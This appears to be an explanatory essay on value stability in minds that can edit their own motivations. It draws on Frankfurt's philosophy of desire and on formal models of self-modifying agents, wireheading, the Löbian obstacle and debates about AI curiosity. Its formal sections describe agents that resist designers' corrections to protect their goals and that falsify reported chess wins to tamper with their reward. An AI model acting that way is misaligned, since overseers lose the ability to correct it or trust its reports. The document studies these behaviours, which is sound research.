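# Value stability in minds that can edit their own motivations

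## Drives, biological anchors and the ability to edit oneself

Value stability is the degree to which an agent keeps caring about the same things over time. In humans it depends partly on reflection and habit, and partly on the body, which keeps producing hunger, fear and attachment whether or not the person approves of them. Philosophers and AI researchers ask what would happen to it in a mind that could change its own motivations directly. The usual candidates are AI systems that can alter their own code or parameters, and brain emulations, which would be working software copies of particular human brains. Nobody has yet built a human brain emulation, so the subject rests partly on argument and partly on indirect evidence from drugs, therapy, meditation and experiments on AI systems.

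A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes can refuse the next one, avoid friends who smoke, or take a medicine that dulls the craving. She cannot simply remove the craving, and it may return after months without a cigarette. A program has a comparable disposition if certain stored numbers make it favour one kind of action whenever a certain cue appears. If the program has permission to change those numbers and can tell which ones produce the disposition, it can remove the disposition by setting them to zero, and no chemistry will bring it back. Both conditions are hard to meet, though neither is an obstacle quite like the smoker's nervous system. In a large neural network, a single disposition usually depends on a great many numbers, and finding the right ones is itself a research problem.

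### Drives, values and endorsement

A *drive* is a motivation, such as hunger, curiosity or attachment, that pushes behaviour before any reasoning. A *value* is something an agent cares about and uses to judge outcomes, whether or not a drive supports it. The two often coincide, as when a parent is attached to a child and also values the child's welfare. They conflict when a smoker craves cigarettes but would rather not smoke.

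The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, treats a degree of stability as part of what it means to value something. Someone who wants to flick away a crumb may not mind if the desire vanishes, but someone who cares about something wants to go on wanting it and takes steps to refresh the desire if it fades. Humans can do this only indirectly, for example by renewing a vow or avoiding temptation. A mind that could edit its own motivations could do it much more directly.

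A *biological anchor* is a bodily or genetic mechanism that holds a drive in place or restores it after a disturbance. Appetite, for example, returns a few hours after a meal, whatever the person thinks of it. Frankfurt lists several concerns that belong to human nature from the start, including staying alive, avoiding crippling injury, keeping some minimal contact with other people, and escaping chronic suffering and endless boredom. He thinks the love of living presumably comes from natural selection, and that people hold on to it without needing reasons. An *editable mind* is one whose motivations can be changed directly, by the mind itself or by another party, and not only through experience.

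Frankfurt's earlier essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982) provides the easiest vocabulary for describing what such a mind might do with this power. A first-order desire is a desire to do something or to refrain from it. A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for a stronger form, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. As an example of a second-order desire without a volition, he imagines a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel the desire for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but has no wish to take it. For an editable mind this difference is practical, because installing a desire and giving it control over behaviour could be two separate edits.

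Frankfurt then imagines three addicts with the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it in vain. The willing addict is delighted with his, and if it began to weaken he would do whatever he could to restore it. The wanton addict may reason skilfully about how to get the drug but has no preference about which of his desires moves him. Real cravings may be resistible, and Heyman (2017) treats whether people who meet the diagnostic criteria for substance dependence can quit voluntarily as an empirical question. Frankfurt assumes an irresistible craving only to hold the craving constant while the attitude towards it varies.

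The unwilling addict, the willing addict and the wanton all take the drug, so an observer who only counted doses could not tell them apart. Suppose each then receives a switch that deletes the craving. The unwilling addict uses it at once. The willing addict leaves it alone, which makes his craving an *endorsed drive*, one that its owner wants to keep on reflection. The wanton acts on whichever desire is strongest that day. He might use the switch because the drug has become expensive, without ever asking whether he wants to be someone without the craving.

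The addicts also show that owning a desire is different from controlling it. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that the willing and the unwilling addict both lack control over what they do, but differ in how far the act expresses the self. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon likewise allows that a desire may belong to a person because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires, even if she did not freely adopt it. People probably own most of their drives in this way but have little control over them.

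Frankfurt calls the willing addict's desire overdetermined: it moves him both because he is physiologically addicted and because he wants it to. If he had a switch that turned off the physiological addiction, any craving that remained would be there because he wanted it. The same would hold for affection or curiosity in a mind that can edit itself. People now have these drives by nature and also approve of them, but in an editable mind the drives would depend on approval alone.

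### The argument in premises

The case for expecting editable minds to end up with unfamiliar drives has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Human drives depend partly on biology that people cannot rewrite at will.
2. A system that learns from human data may acquire similar drives without that biological support.
3. A system able to edit itself will judge each possible edit by the preferences it has at the time.
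4. So the drives it keeps may differ from the ones that humans keep.

Frankfurt defends something close to the opening premise when he writes that "Our will is not invariably subject to our will." People can arrange their lives to make a love more or less likely, but they cannot start or stop loving by deciding to.

The idea that an AI system could pick up drives from human data needs evidence as well as argument. A system that learns to predict human writing about hunger, grief and jealousy might acquire dispositions that work like drives, or it might only learn to describe drives. If it did acquire such dispositions, it would have no hormones or blood sugar to restore them after an edit. Its developers could restore them by retraining it, so an AI system's anchor, if it has one, may lie in its developers' procedures.

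Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, defend the premise about present preferences in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, yet people who reflect on their lives would rather love a few children than spend all their time in sperm or egg donor clinics. People judge by the preferences they have rather than by what natural selection favored. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to do the same. It could understand exactly what its developers had wanted it to be and still have no reason of its own to become that.

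This premise is weaker than it looks, because present preferences can include a preference for letting experience change them. Nora Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, gathers examples from other philosophers. Agnes Callard describes people who set out to acquire a value they cannot yet fully grasp, such as a taste for haute cuisine. L. A. Paul describes experiences, such as parenthood, that change people in ways they could not have foreseen, and that people do not generally go out of their way to avoid. Ammann herself argues that a mind with limited resources, as any real AI system would be, cannot start out with a complete picture of the world. Sooner or later it will meet a situation about which it has no evaluative stance, and it can form one only by changing its values to some extent. An agent can therefore judge every edit by the values it holds at the time and still end up with values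 far from those it started with.

How much an AI that can edit its drives would differ from humans depends on whether one compares it with humans as they are, with many drives nobody chose, or with humans who had the same editing power. An AI that discarded jealousy would differ from people today, but perhaps not from people who could discard it too. Frankfurt gives a reason to think that people would keep some of their drives even if they could edit them. He argues that a wholehearted lover cannot bring himself to take steps that would make his love fade, even when such steps exist. That obstacle lies in the will, so it would remain even if biology no longer fixed the drive in place. But he also regards these necessities as contingent. Humans could conceivably have had a different will, and an AI system might have one from the start.

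### Editing by oneself and editing by others

Other people can also choose an agent's edits, as developers ordinarily do when they train and retrain AI systems. Who chooses the change matters more than who carries it out. A smoker who pays a therapist to weaken her craving is in effect editing herself. If someone weakened it without her knowledge, the result in her brain could be identical, but she would have had no part in choosing it.

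Frankfurt holds that people become responsible for a disposition by identifying with it, whether or not they caused themselves to have it. In the 1971 essay he considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately made an addict, and concludes that both may be fully, though not solely, responsible for the drug-taking. Watson objects that Frankfurt's distinctions handle compulsive desires well but do not address where second-order attitudes come from. The citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions its members to be content, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions.

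Watson also doubts that second-order desires have any special standing. He says they are simply further desires unless the person identifies with them in turn. This becomes a practical problem in an editable mind, since an editor could rewrite both the smoker's craving and her opinion of it in the same session. Afterwards she would endorse everything she found in herself. Asking an agent whether it approves of its present values therefore cannot settle whether those values are still its own. A better test is to ask the agent as it was before the change whether it approves of the new values. The usual definition of *value drift* includes this test, because it counts a change in values as drift if the agent did not choose it or would have rejected it beforehand. People have to rely on memory and old diaries to apply the test, but someone can keep a copy of a software agent from before the edit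 and ask it.

### How fixed "unchangeable" biology is

People cannot rewrite their biology at will, but they can influence it to some degree. Ammann describes a gradient from values that owe a lot to evolution and seldom change, such as not being hungry, to those that come from experience and change easily, such as a liking for particular foods. Even the deeply rooted values can change somewhat, as drugs that lower appetite show. Frankfurt wavers a little on whether the constraints behind universal human concerns are permanent. He describes them as never changing, but a few paragraphs later grants that people suppose their permanence "rightly or wrongly".

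Whether a drive returns after being disturbed is a more useful measure than whether it can change. If a person's hunger returns when she stops taking an appetite-lowering drug, the drug overrode the anchor without moving it. If her hunger never returned, the anchor itself would have moved. The precision and side effects of the change also matter, since a drug that dulls one craving may dull other interests too.

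Programs also vary in how well they can edit themselves. A program that cannot write to its own parameters, or does not know which ones to change, is in much the same position as the smoker. If developers retrain an AI system every few months, they may undo its edits as reliably as a dieter's appetite returns. The argument's contrast between humans and AI systems is therefore about how directly, precisely and lastingly each can change its drives, and changes in either could narrow the gap.

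### Four predictions

The argument leaves open what an editable mind would actually do, and writers on the subject have defended or feared four different outcomes.

The first possibility is drift, though not every change in values counts as drift. Ammann gives the example of Clara, who once understood honesty as not knowingly saying false things and later extended it to cover other kinds of deception. Her earlier self could well accept the extension. A change would be evidence of drift if the earlier agent rejected it after being given a full description. It would also be evidence of drift if two copies of one mind ended up far apart after trivial differences in experience and neither had chosen its path. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly suggest that small twists in the early thoughts of a self-modifying AI could decide which of its preferences win out.

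*Goal preservation* is an agent's tendency to protect its current goals because changing them would make them less likely to be achieved. Constancy is poor evidence for it, since a program that nobody disturbs will also look constant. Better evidence would be an agent that gives something up to refuse or reverse an edit. The willing addict does this when he renews a fading craving.

An agent might instead keep only the drives it endorses. The evidence for this would be that it removes some drives and keeps others, following the second-order desires it expressed before it could edit itself. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, think an AI might remove a curiosity impulse it was not fond of. This outcome is compatible with goal preservation, because an agent can discard a drive for the sake of a goal. The difference is whether the agent keeps a drive it does not endorse, as it would if it protected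 all its motivations equally.

Finally, the agent may fix its values permanently, so that later evidence or reflection no longer changes them. This is known as *lock-in*. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI which modifies itself for long enough would probably settle into a "reflective equilibrium", in which its core preferences change only in minor ways or not at all. Long stability alone would be weak evidence of lock-in, because the agent might have met nothing that gave it reason to change. Stronger evidence would be an agent that no longer changes its values in response to the kinds of arguments that used to change them, or one that removes its own ability to make further edits. An agent's values can also drift for a while and then lock in. No experiment can run long enough to confirm that values are permanently fixed, so researchers have to look for the mechanism that would keep them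 fixed.

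## Formal models of agents that can rewrite their own goals

### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

Formal work on goal preservation starts from an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) claims that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals from change, whatever those goals were. Such a system chooses actions by predicting their consequences and checking how well they serve its current goal. It can predict that if its goal changes, it will work towards something else from then on. That outcome is usually bad for the current goal, so the system refuses the change. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being altered to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

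Omohundro uses "drive" for any tendency a system will have unless its designers counteract it, including one it reaches by reasoning. He also expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals until they could express them as a *utility function*, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the system wants it.

Omohundro allowed that a system would change its own goals in some unusual cases. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would give up some of its original goals to avoid destruction. The 2020 journal article *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* adds a bargaining case, in which an AI that expected blackmail might rewrite itself to hate giving in and make sure potential blackmailers knew it. In each case, the system changes its goals because refusing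 would serve its present goals even worse.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent calculates the value of the future. In their model, the agent acts at each time step and receives an observation from the world. A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, based on everything that has happened so far. The agent discounts later steps, multiplying their scores by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The most that any future can be worth is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

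Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by splitting every action into a part that affects the world and a part that selects the agent's utility function for the next step. The agent can keep its current utility function by selecting it again. They also study agents that directly rewrite their *policy*, the rule that determines an agent's action given everything that has happened so far.

An agent of this kind needs a way to calculate Q, the value of an action. In the formulas below, h is the history after the world responds to the action, and E is the average over the possible responses. uₜ is the agent's present utility function, and uₜ₊₁ is the one it has selected for the next step. V(h; π) is the value of everything after h if the agent follows policy π.

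- A *hedonistic* agent uses Q = E[uₜ₊₁(h) + γV(h; π)]. It scores each step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent uses Q = E[uₜ(h) + γV(h; π)]. It scores the whole future with its present utility function, but it assumes that its present policy π will go on making the choices even if it has modified itself.
- A *realistic* agent uses Q = E[uₜ(h) + γV(h; πₜ₊₁)]. It also scores the whole future with its present utility function, but it predicts that the modified policy πₜ₊₁ will make the later choices.

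Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its designer wants it to find good moves, but the agent discovers a bug in the interface that lets it submit a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1.

As an invented example, suppose the agent plays one game per step, scoring 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and γ is 0.9. The agent wins 60 per cent of its games while it cares about winning. Once it has a goal that is always satisfied, it has no reason to play well and wins only 10 per cent.

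| Agent | Value of keeping the chess goal | Value of switching | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Refuses |

Keeping the chess goal is worth 0.6 per step, for a discounted total of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The hedonistic agent scores every step after the switch with the new function, which always gives 1, so it values switching at the maximum of 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep winning 60 per cent of its games whether or not it switches, so it values both options equally. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from the current game, which it still plays properly, but expects to win only 10 per cent of later games. Those games are worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, or 0.9 after one step of discounting, so it values switching at 1.5, well below the 6 from keeping its goal.

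The realistic agent would refuse to switch goals even if it won only 11 per cent of its chess games while trying, because keeping the goal would be worth 1.1 and switching would be worth 1.01. A demanding goal can leave an agent with poor prospects without giving it any reason to prefer an easier goal, as long as it judges the easier goal by the demanding one.

For the hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is always an optimal policy, because that function yields 1/(1−γ) and no future can be worth more. For the ignorant agent, Everitt and colleagues compare two policies that differ only in one self-modification. The agent leaves that modification out when it predicts the future, so it values both policies exactly the same and may damage itself by accident.

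The proof for the realistic agent works by induction. The agent starts with a policy that is the best possible by its original goal. A new policy that would respond badly to even one possible observation has a lower expected value, because the model assumes that the agent gives every observation a probability above zero. The agent always picks the best action, so it will not adopt such a policy. Any policy it does adopt must be just as good by the original goal, and the same reasoning then applies to the next policy it adopts.

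Everitt and colleagues concede that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because the realistic value function measures expected success at the original goal. They also prove that every optimal realistic agent makes only harmless modifications. For instance, it may rewrite itself to run faster if it would make equally good choices afterwards. Earlier work by Bill Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, which is true even of ignorant agents.

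Goal preservation can also cause trouble. If the designers gave the agent the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended its utility function to change as it learned more about what people want, a realistic agent will prefer to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because it judges future outcomes by its present function. Designers might avoid this lock-in by writing the learning into a single fixed function, such as one that scores outcomes by what the evidence shows people want. The agent would then have a reason to keep learning.

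### Wireheading

*Wireheading* means acting directly on one's own reward or satisfaction signal instead of on the world. The name refers to experiments in which animals electrically stimulated their own brains. In this broad sense, the chess agent that switches to an always-satisfied goal is wireheading. Everitt and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for an agent that tampers with the evidence or reward it receives from its environment, and they call the goal switch "hedonistic self-modification".

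The theorem covers only changes to the agent's goal, so tampering with the reward signal is treated separately. The chess agent's original utility function equals the reward that the interface sends it. If the agent could make the interface report false wins, the original function would value them as highly as real ones. In the numerical example, tampering would be worth 10 and honest play 6. A realistic agent would therefore refuse to change its goal but would tamper with the interface to satisfy it.

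Omohundro expected almost all systems to protect their measurements of utility as well as their goals, but whether they would depends on what the utility function refers to. For example, an agent has a reason to keep its scoreboard accurate if its function scores games actually won, but a reason to falsify the report if it scores the reported result. Everitt and colleagues note that a utility function, unlike a plain reward signal, can take the agent's own actions into account, which can prevent some of this self-deception.

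### What the result assumes

The theorem about realistic agents holds under several conditions:

- The agent starts with an optimal policy and always chooses the action with the highest expected value.
- It knows which of its actions modify it and what the modifications will do.
- Neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on whether it has modified itself.
- Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps at a constant rate.
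- Only the agent changes its utility function, so nobody else edits it or changes it back.
- The agent has a utility function that it can replace while leaving everything else as it was.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time. This strengthens the result, since an agent that refuses harmful edits when it can make any edit will also refuse them when it has fewer options.

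Omohundro's exceptions do not contradict the theorem because they break its condition on beliefs. An agent that changes its goal in return for payment, or to deter a blackmailer, expects other agents to treat it differently afterwards, whereas the world in the model never reacts to the agent's choice of utility function. In the example, if someone promised to win 80 per cent of the agent's games on its behalf after it switched, switching would be worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.8, and the realistic agent would accept. Goal preservation is therefore less secure for an agent that others can observe and bargain with.

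### When the agent makes small mistakes

No real agent chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model of Everitt and colleagues but gave the agent small imperfections. They found that errors in the agent's knowledge do no more harm when it can rewrite itself than when it cannot, but the harm from errors in its choices can grow exponentially.

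Tětek and colleagues model imperfect choice with an agent whose first decision, including its choice of successor, may fall short of the best option by up to a small amount ε. They show that the loss from step t onwards, measured at step t, can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum of 1/(1−γ). If γ is again 0.9 and ε is 0.1, one per cent of the maximum value of 10, the possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 1 by step 23, and the full 10 by step 45.

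Discounting causes this growth. At the start, the agent counts a disaster 44 steps away at less than one per cent of its full size. An agent with a tolerance of 0.1 can therefore select a successor that will perform well for a while and then fail completely, and still count as nearly optimal. If the agent could not rewrite itself and stayed within ε of the best option at every step, its loss from any later step would never exceed ε. Heavier discounting makes the decay faster, and with γ = 0.5 the possible loss doubles at every step.

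An agent with limited knowledge behaves differently because it still chooses perfectly given its own utility function and beliefs. If its utility function is slightly wrong, it will select successors that are optimal by that function and refuse any that are not, for the reason given by Everitt and colleagues, so the original error persists but does not grow. If the utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step and γ is 0.9, the agent can lose at most 0.2 out of 10, however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues prove similar fixed limits for an agent with inaccurate beliefs about its environment and for one that discounts the future too heavily.

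These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would do this badly. They also point out that the decay should not trouble anyone who really values the future at the agent's discount rate, because the total loss by that measure is still at most ε. The decay matters if the designers care about the long run and added discounting only to make the calculation manageable.

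The model has nothing like a biological anchor, and Tětek and colleagues assume that no human operator corrects the agent. Digital error correction can prevent accidental changes to stored goals, but it would also preserve a bad rewrite that the agent had chosen. Regular correction from outside might keep the losses small, though a realistic agent would have a reason to resist some corrections.

### Trusting a successor

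Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can calculate how well a successor would perform. In practice, an agent might want a successor because it would be more intelligent, and then the agent could not predict each of the successor's choices. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute report *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. An Alignment Forum article of the same name uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. People could not predict its moves, but they could justifiably conclude from the way it searched through possible games that it was trying to win.

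An agent that required proof instead of good reasons would run into Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of logical rules, that the action is safe. It designs a successor that uses the same rules but searches for proofs much faster. The agent cannot check every action the successor will take, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. Since the two share the same rules, the agent would have to prove that its own rules never lead to a false conclusion about safety.

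Löb's theorem prevents a sound agent from having a general guarantee that whatever its own rules prove is true. The theorem applies to any set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such rules can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", they can already prove S. Suppose S is the claim that some dangerous action is safe. An agent with the general guarantee would have "if S is provable, then S is true" for this S too, and could therefore prove that the dangerous action is safe. AI researchers call this limit the *Löbian obstacle*. The agent can still vouch for a successor with weaker rules, but that successor could vouch only for one with even weaker rules, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

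The theorem concerns only proof, so an agent that settled for strong evidence could still approve a successor as capable as itself. But it would sometimes approve the wrong one, and such errors compound in the model of Tětek and colleagues.

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that, under certain kinds of update, an outside inspector has no algorithm that can tell in advance, for every program, whether a self-modification will leave its safety status unchanged. He relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. He treats keeping the same safety status after the next update as one such property, and shows that under those kinds of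 update some programs have it and others lack it.

He then draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can decide whether a system will be safe after its next update, even when it is known to be safe now. His own example shows that this does not follow. A program in the example counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update makes it answer only when the input is zero. This makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe now also knows that it will be unsafe afterwards. The undecidable question is whether the program was safe to begin with.

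For some updates, no algorithm can predict in general whether the update is safe. Suppose the updated program treats its old answer to input zero as the number of another program, and answers any input other than zero only after that other program has finished running. Predicting whether the update is safe then requires predicting whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every program.

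Such results rule out a method that works for every program and update, but a designer can refuse any update that comes without a proof. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that requiring a proof with each modification makes it possible to prove properties of a system that inspects and modifies itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which Everitt and colleagues describe, similarly rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Such a system will reject some harmless changes because nobody has found a proof, and Löb's theorem limits what it can prove about changes to its own proof checker.

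### Would an AI want to improve itself?

The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that perhaps an agent should not build a successor if it cannot be sure the successor will share its goals. He points out that people fear advanced AI because it might pursue goals that conflict with theirs and be better at achieving them. An AI considering whether to create a more capable version of itself has the same reason for fear. Omohundro listed self-improvement and goal preservation as drives that advanced systems would share, but Salib argues that the two conflict.

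Salib argues that an AI may not be able to give its successor the same goal, because the successor may not end up caring about the objective used to train it. He describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all of the keys before opening the last chest.

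An AI trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a better successor on the same objective, the successor might learn to value casting instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original would see it as wasting metal. Exact copies would need no new training, but if the original's goal were to bend metal itself, each copy would be a rival. Salib considers faster hardware a relatively safe improvement, though not completely safe.

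Salib then considers the order in which an AI might acquire three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and making an improved version share its goals. He expects recognition to come first because it is the easiest, and shared goals to come last because nobody has solved that problem. He therefore predicts that progress will level off around human-level ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

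To test the argument, suppose the realistic agent from the chess example can create a successor that will win 90 per cent of its games if it shares the agent's goal, and 10 per cent if it does not. If p is the probability that it shares the goal, creating it is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × (9p + (1 − p)), or 1.5 + 7.2p. Not creating it is worth 6, so the agent should create the successor if p is greater than 0.625.

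The danger that Salib describes is a reason for caution, but whether it is decisive depends on the odds and on how well the agent is already doing. A weak agent has less to lose, so it would accept worse odds. If it wins only 20 per cent of its games, its present prospects are worth 2, and it should create the successor as soon as p exceeds 0.125. An agent that could test a successor on a small scale and shut it down if it misbehaved would also accept worse odds.

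The argument also applies only to some agents. A hedonistic agent would not mind if its successor had different goals, and an ignorant agent would not foresee the difference. Salib's evidence that an AI would recognise the danger is that OpenAI's GPT-4 could explain it on request. An example of a system turning down an improvement would be stronger evidence, but he gives none. His prediction also covers only improvements that AIs choose. If human developers keep training more capable systems, or if AIs race one another as companies and countries do, progress can continue even if each AI would rather stop.

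Salib suggests that AIs might avoid such a race by showing each other their code, or by recognising that they are copies of one another. He admits that reading another system's plans from its code may be hard. His main argument depends on AIs being unable to read the goals of the systems they create. If plans are just as hard to read, showing code will not help AIs cooperate.

### Minds without a separate goal

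In all of these models except Salib's informal one, the goal is a separate component. The chess agent can replace its utility function without losing its knowledge of chess, its picture of the world or its ability to plan. Salib notes that a trained network's goals are instead spread across its parameters. Changing the parameters that make such a system curious might also change what it knows or how well it reasons. In that case, the system could not calculate the value of an edit as the realistic agent does, because it would not know what successor the edit would produce.

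The models also distinguish sharply between learning and self-modification. Everitt and colleagues point out that a program that changes its habits by trial and error does not modify its policy in their sense, because it follows one fixed rule for how its habits should respond to experience. Under this definition, a person who slowly acquires a taste for haute cuisine has not modified herself, so the theorem about realistic agents does not establish whether what she cared about before will survive.

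Tětek and colleagues also point out that an agent that is physically part of its environment can change itself by persuading its operator, exploiting a bug or influencing the design of the next version, and that there may be no clear boundary between these acts and ordinary behaviour. A parent's affection for her child is similarly hard to separate from the rest of her thinking, because it affects what she notices, remembers and worries about. If she could delete the affection, she would also change how she thinks about the child, including whether she saw anything wrong with having deleted it.

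## Arguments about which drives a reflecting mind would keep

An agent that protects its goals, as the realistic agent in the formal models does, may still discard many of its drives. A chess player who wants to win has no reason to keep a sentimental attachment to her pawns if it makes her lose games. Which drives a mind keeps depends on what it thinks of each one when it examines itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to curiosity in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are responding to the hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI would develop humanlike feelings because those feelings are useful.

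### The curiosity argument

The argument begins with a mind that, like the realistic agent, judges possible changes by its present preferences. Suppose an alien offers you a pill that will make you care about making tiny titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it, you would beg people not to change you back, because then there would be fewer cubes, but that gives you no reason to take it now. Likewise, an AI that wanted only titanium cubes would turn down happiness, even if it correctly predicted that it would never want to change back once happy.

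Yudkowsky and Soares then separate the impulse to investigate from people's attitude toward it. People enjoy satisfying their curiosity and approve of being curious. They may even feel some kinship with a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the trash. This fondness depends on further machinery in the brain, and an AI could have the impulse without the fondness.

The remaining step is that an agent can get the benefits of curiosity without feeling curious. It can estimate the *value of information*, which is how much better its decisions would turn out on average if it knew something. Suppose digging up a discoloured patch of ground takes an AI 1 unit of effort, and buried treasure is worth 100 units. If one patch in fifty hides treasure, digging yields 2 units on average, so the AI digs, but if only one in two hundred does, digging yields 0.5 and the AI does not dig.

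Yudkowsky and Soares address the objection that curiosity helps even in cases where nobody could have estimated the benefit beforehand. They reply that human instincts about what to investigate reflect a long record of what proved useful. People get very curious about a strange squawking in the bathroom, but not about whether their hands are still attached in the morning. A mind without the feeling could study the same record and adopt a policy of always checking squawks, and of checking odd patches of ground when that takes little effort. It might even improve on human curiosity, which evolved long before science. Students often find the mathematics of lightning dull, for example, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

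An AI that felt curiosity but did not value the feeling would have a reason to replace it with calculation, because curiosity sometimes wastes the AI's finite resources on useless puzzle games. It would not keep the feeling for the sake of pleasure either. Yudkowsky and Soares compare that pleasure to the effect of a drug that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. The drug would not make anyone better at buying groceries, and it might leave some people opening and closing the door without ever getting in.

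### How far the argument holds

The argument works best if the AI values curiosity only as a means. If the AI wants to discover things for their own sake, the reasoning about titanium cubes protects its curiosity. The AI would predict that after the edit it would stop learning things that had no use, and would count that as a loss. A mind may therefore keep a drive because it wants what the drive is for, even if it has no particular attachment to the drive itself. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that large language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

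It is also unclear why an AI's fondness for a drive should decide whether it keeps that drive. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2021) considers the proposal that people should settle conflicts between their preferences by asking which preferences they would prefer to have. He objects that they could equally well change these second-order preferences to fit the first-order ones. Similarly, a curious AI that was not fond of its curiosity could remove the mismatch by becoming fond of it. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that calculation is more efficient than curiosity, so their case for dropping curiosity rests on efficiency as well as on the AI's lack of fondness for it.

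But calculation also uses resources, and if an AI had to estimate the value of investigating every noise and every patch of ground, the estimates might use more than the investigations. It would do better to store a few policies and follow them without recalculating, and a stored policy of checking strange noises is much like a drive. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this. They think pure calculation is the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, but they are more confident of the weaker claim that AIs will not specifically care about curiosity in its human form. The argument therefore supports the expectation of unfamiliar drives better than the expectation of no drives.

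Their example of boredom shows what a mind could lose by replacing a drive with a calculation of its usefulness. Imagine an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice. Once further gains became negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a human would be bored, and it would not care. By exploring thoroughly before settling, the AI would have done everything that boredom is useful for. But people do not want variety only as a way of finding the best cheesecake, so a calculation that copied only the drive's usefulness would lose the rest of what they value in it.

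### Could the fondness come from human writing?

Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that culture spreads attitudes to curiosity, which strongly affect how far people cultivate and endorse it. This suggests the most serious reply to their argument. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of praise for curiosity as well as examples of it. If training passes on the drive, it may also pass on the fondness for it, which would give the AI a reason to keep the drive when it reflected.

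*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a bold version of this reply. It argues that a superintelligence descended from language models would have the deep structure of human values as part of what it is, not as a constraint imposed from outside. By the post's own standard, the claim would be weakened if a system trained on human text developed alien goals and kept them as it became more capable.

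In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell found that OpenAI's GPT-4o could recreate the correlations between people's attitudes, even on quite different topics. This is some evidence that models learn how human attitudes fit together. A model that has learned this presumably knows how a love of discovery relates to a person's other opinions. But Ma and Powell tested how well the model could predict people's attitudes, and it could do that without sharing them, as a pollster can with voters.

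Yudkowsky develops this point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, arguing that training teaches a model to predict human errors, which is different from learning to make them. Asked to play a particular person, such a predictor would work like an actress who guesses which mistakes the person would make and then makes them on purpose. Another of the book's supplements, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, applies the comparison to emotion. An AI that learns to predict how your friend Alice behaves when angry can probably imitate her anger, but learning to do so does not make the AI angry. Similarly, a model could write a moving essay about the joy of finding things out without any fondness for curiosity.

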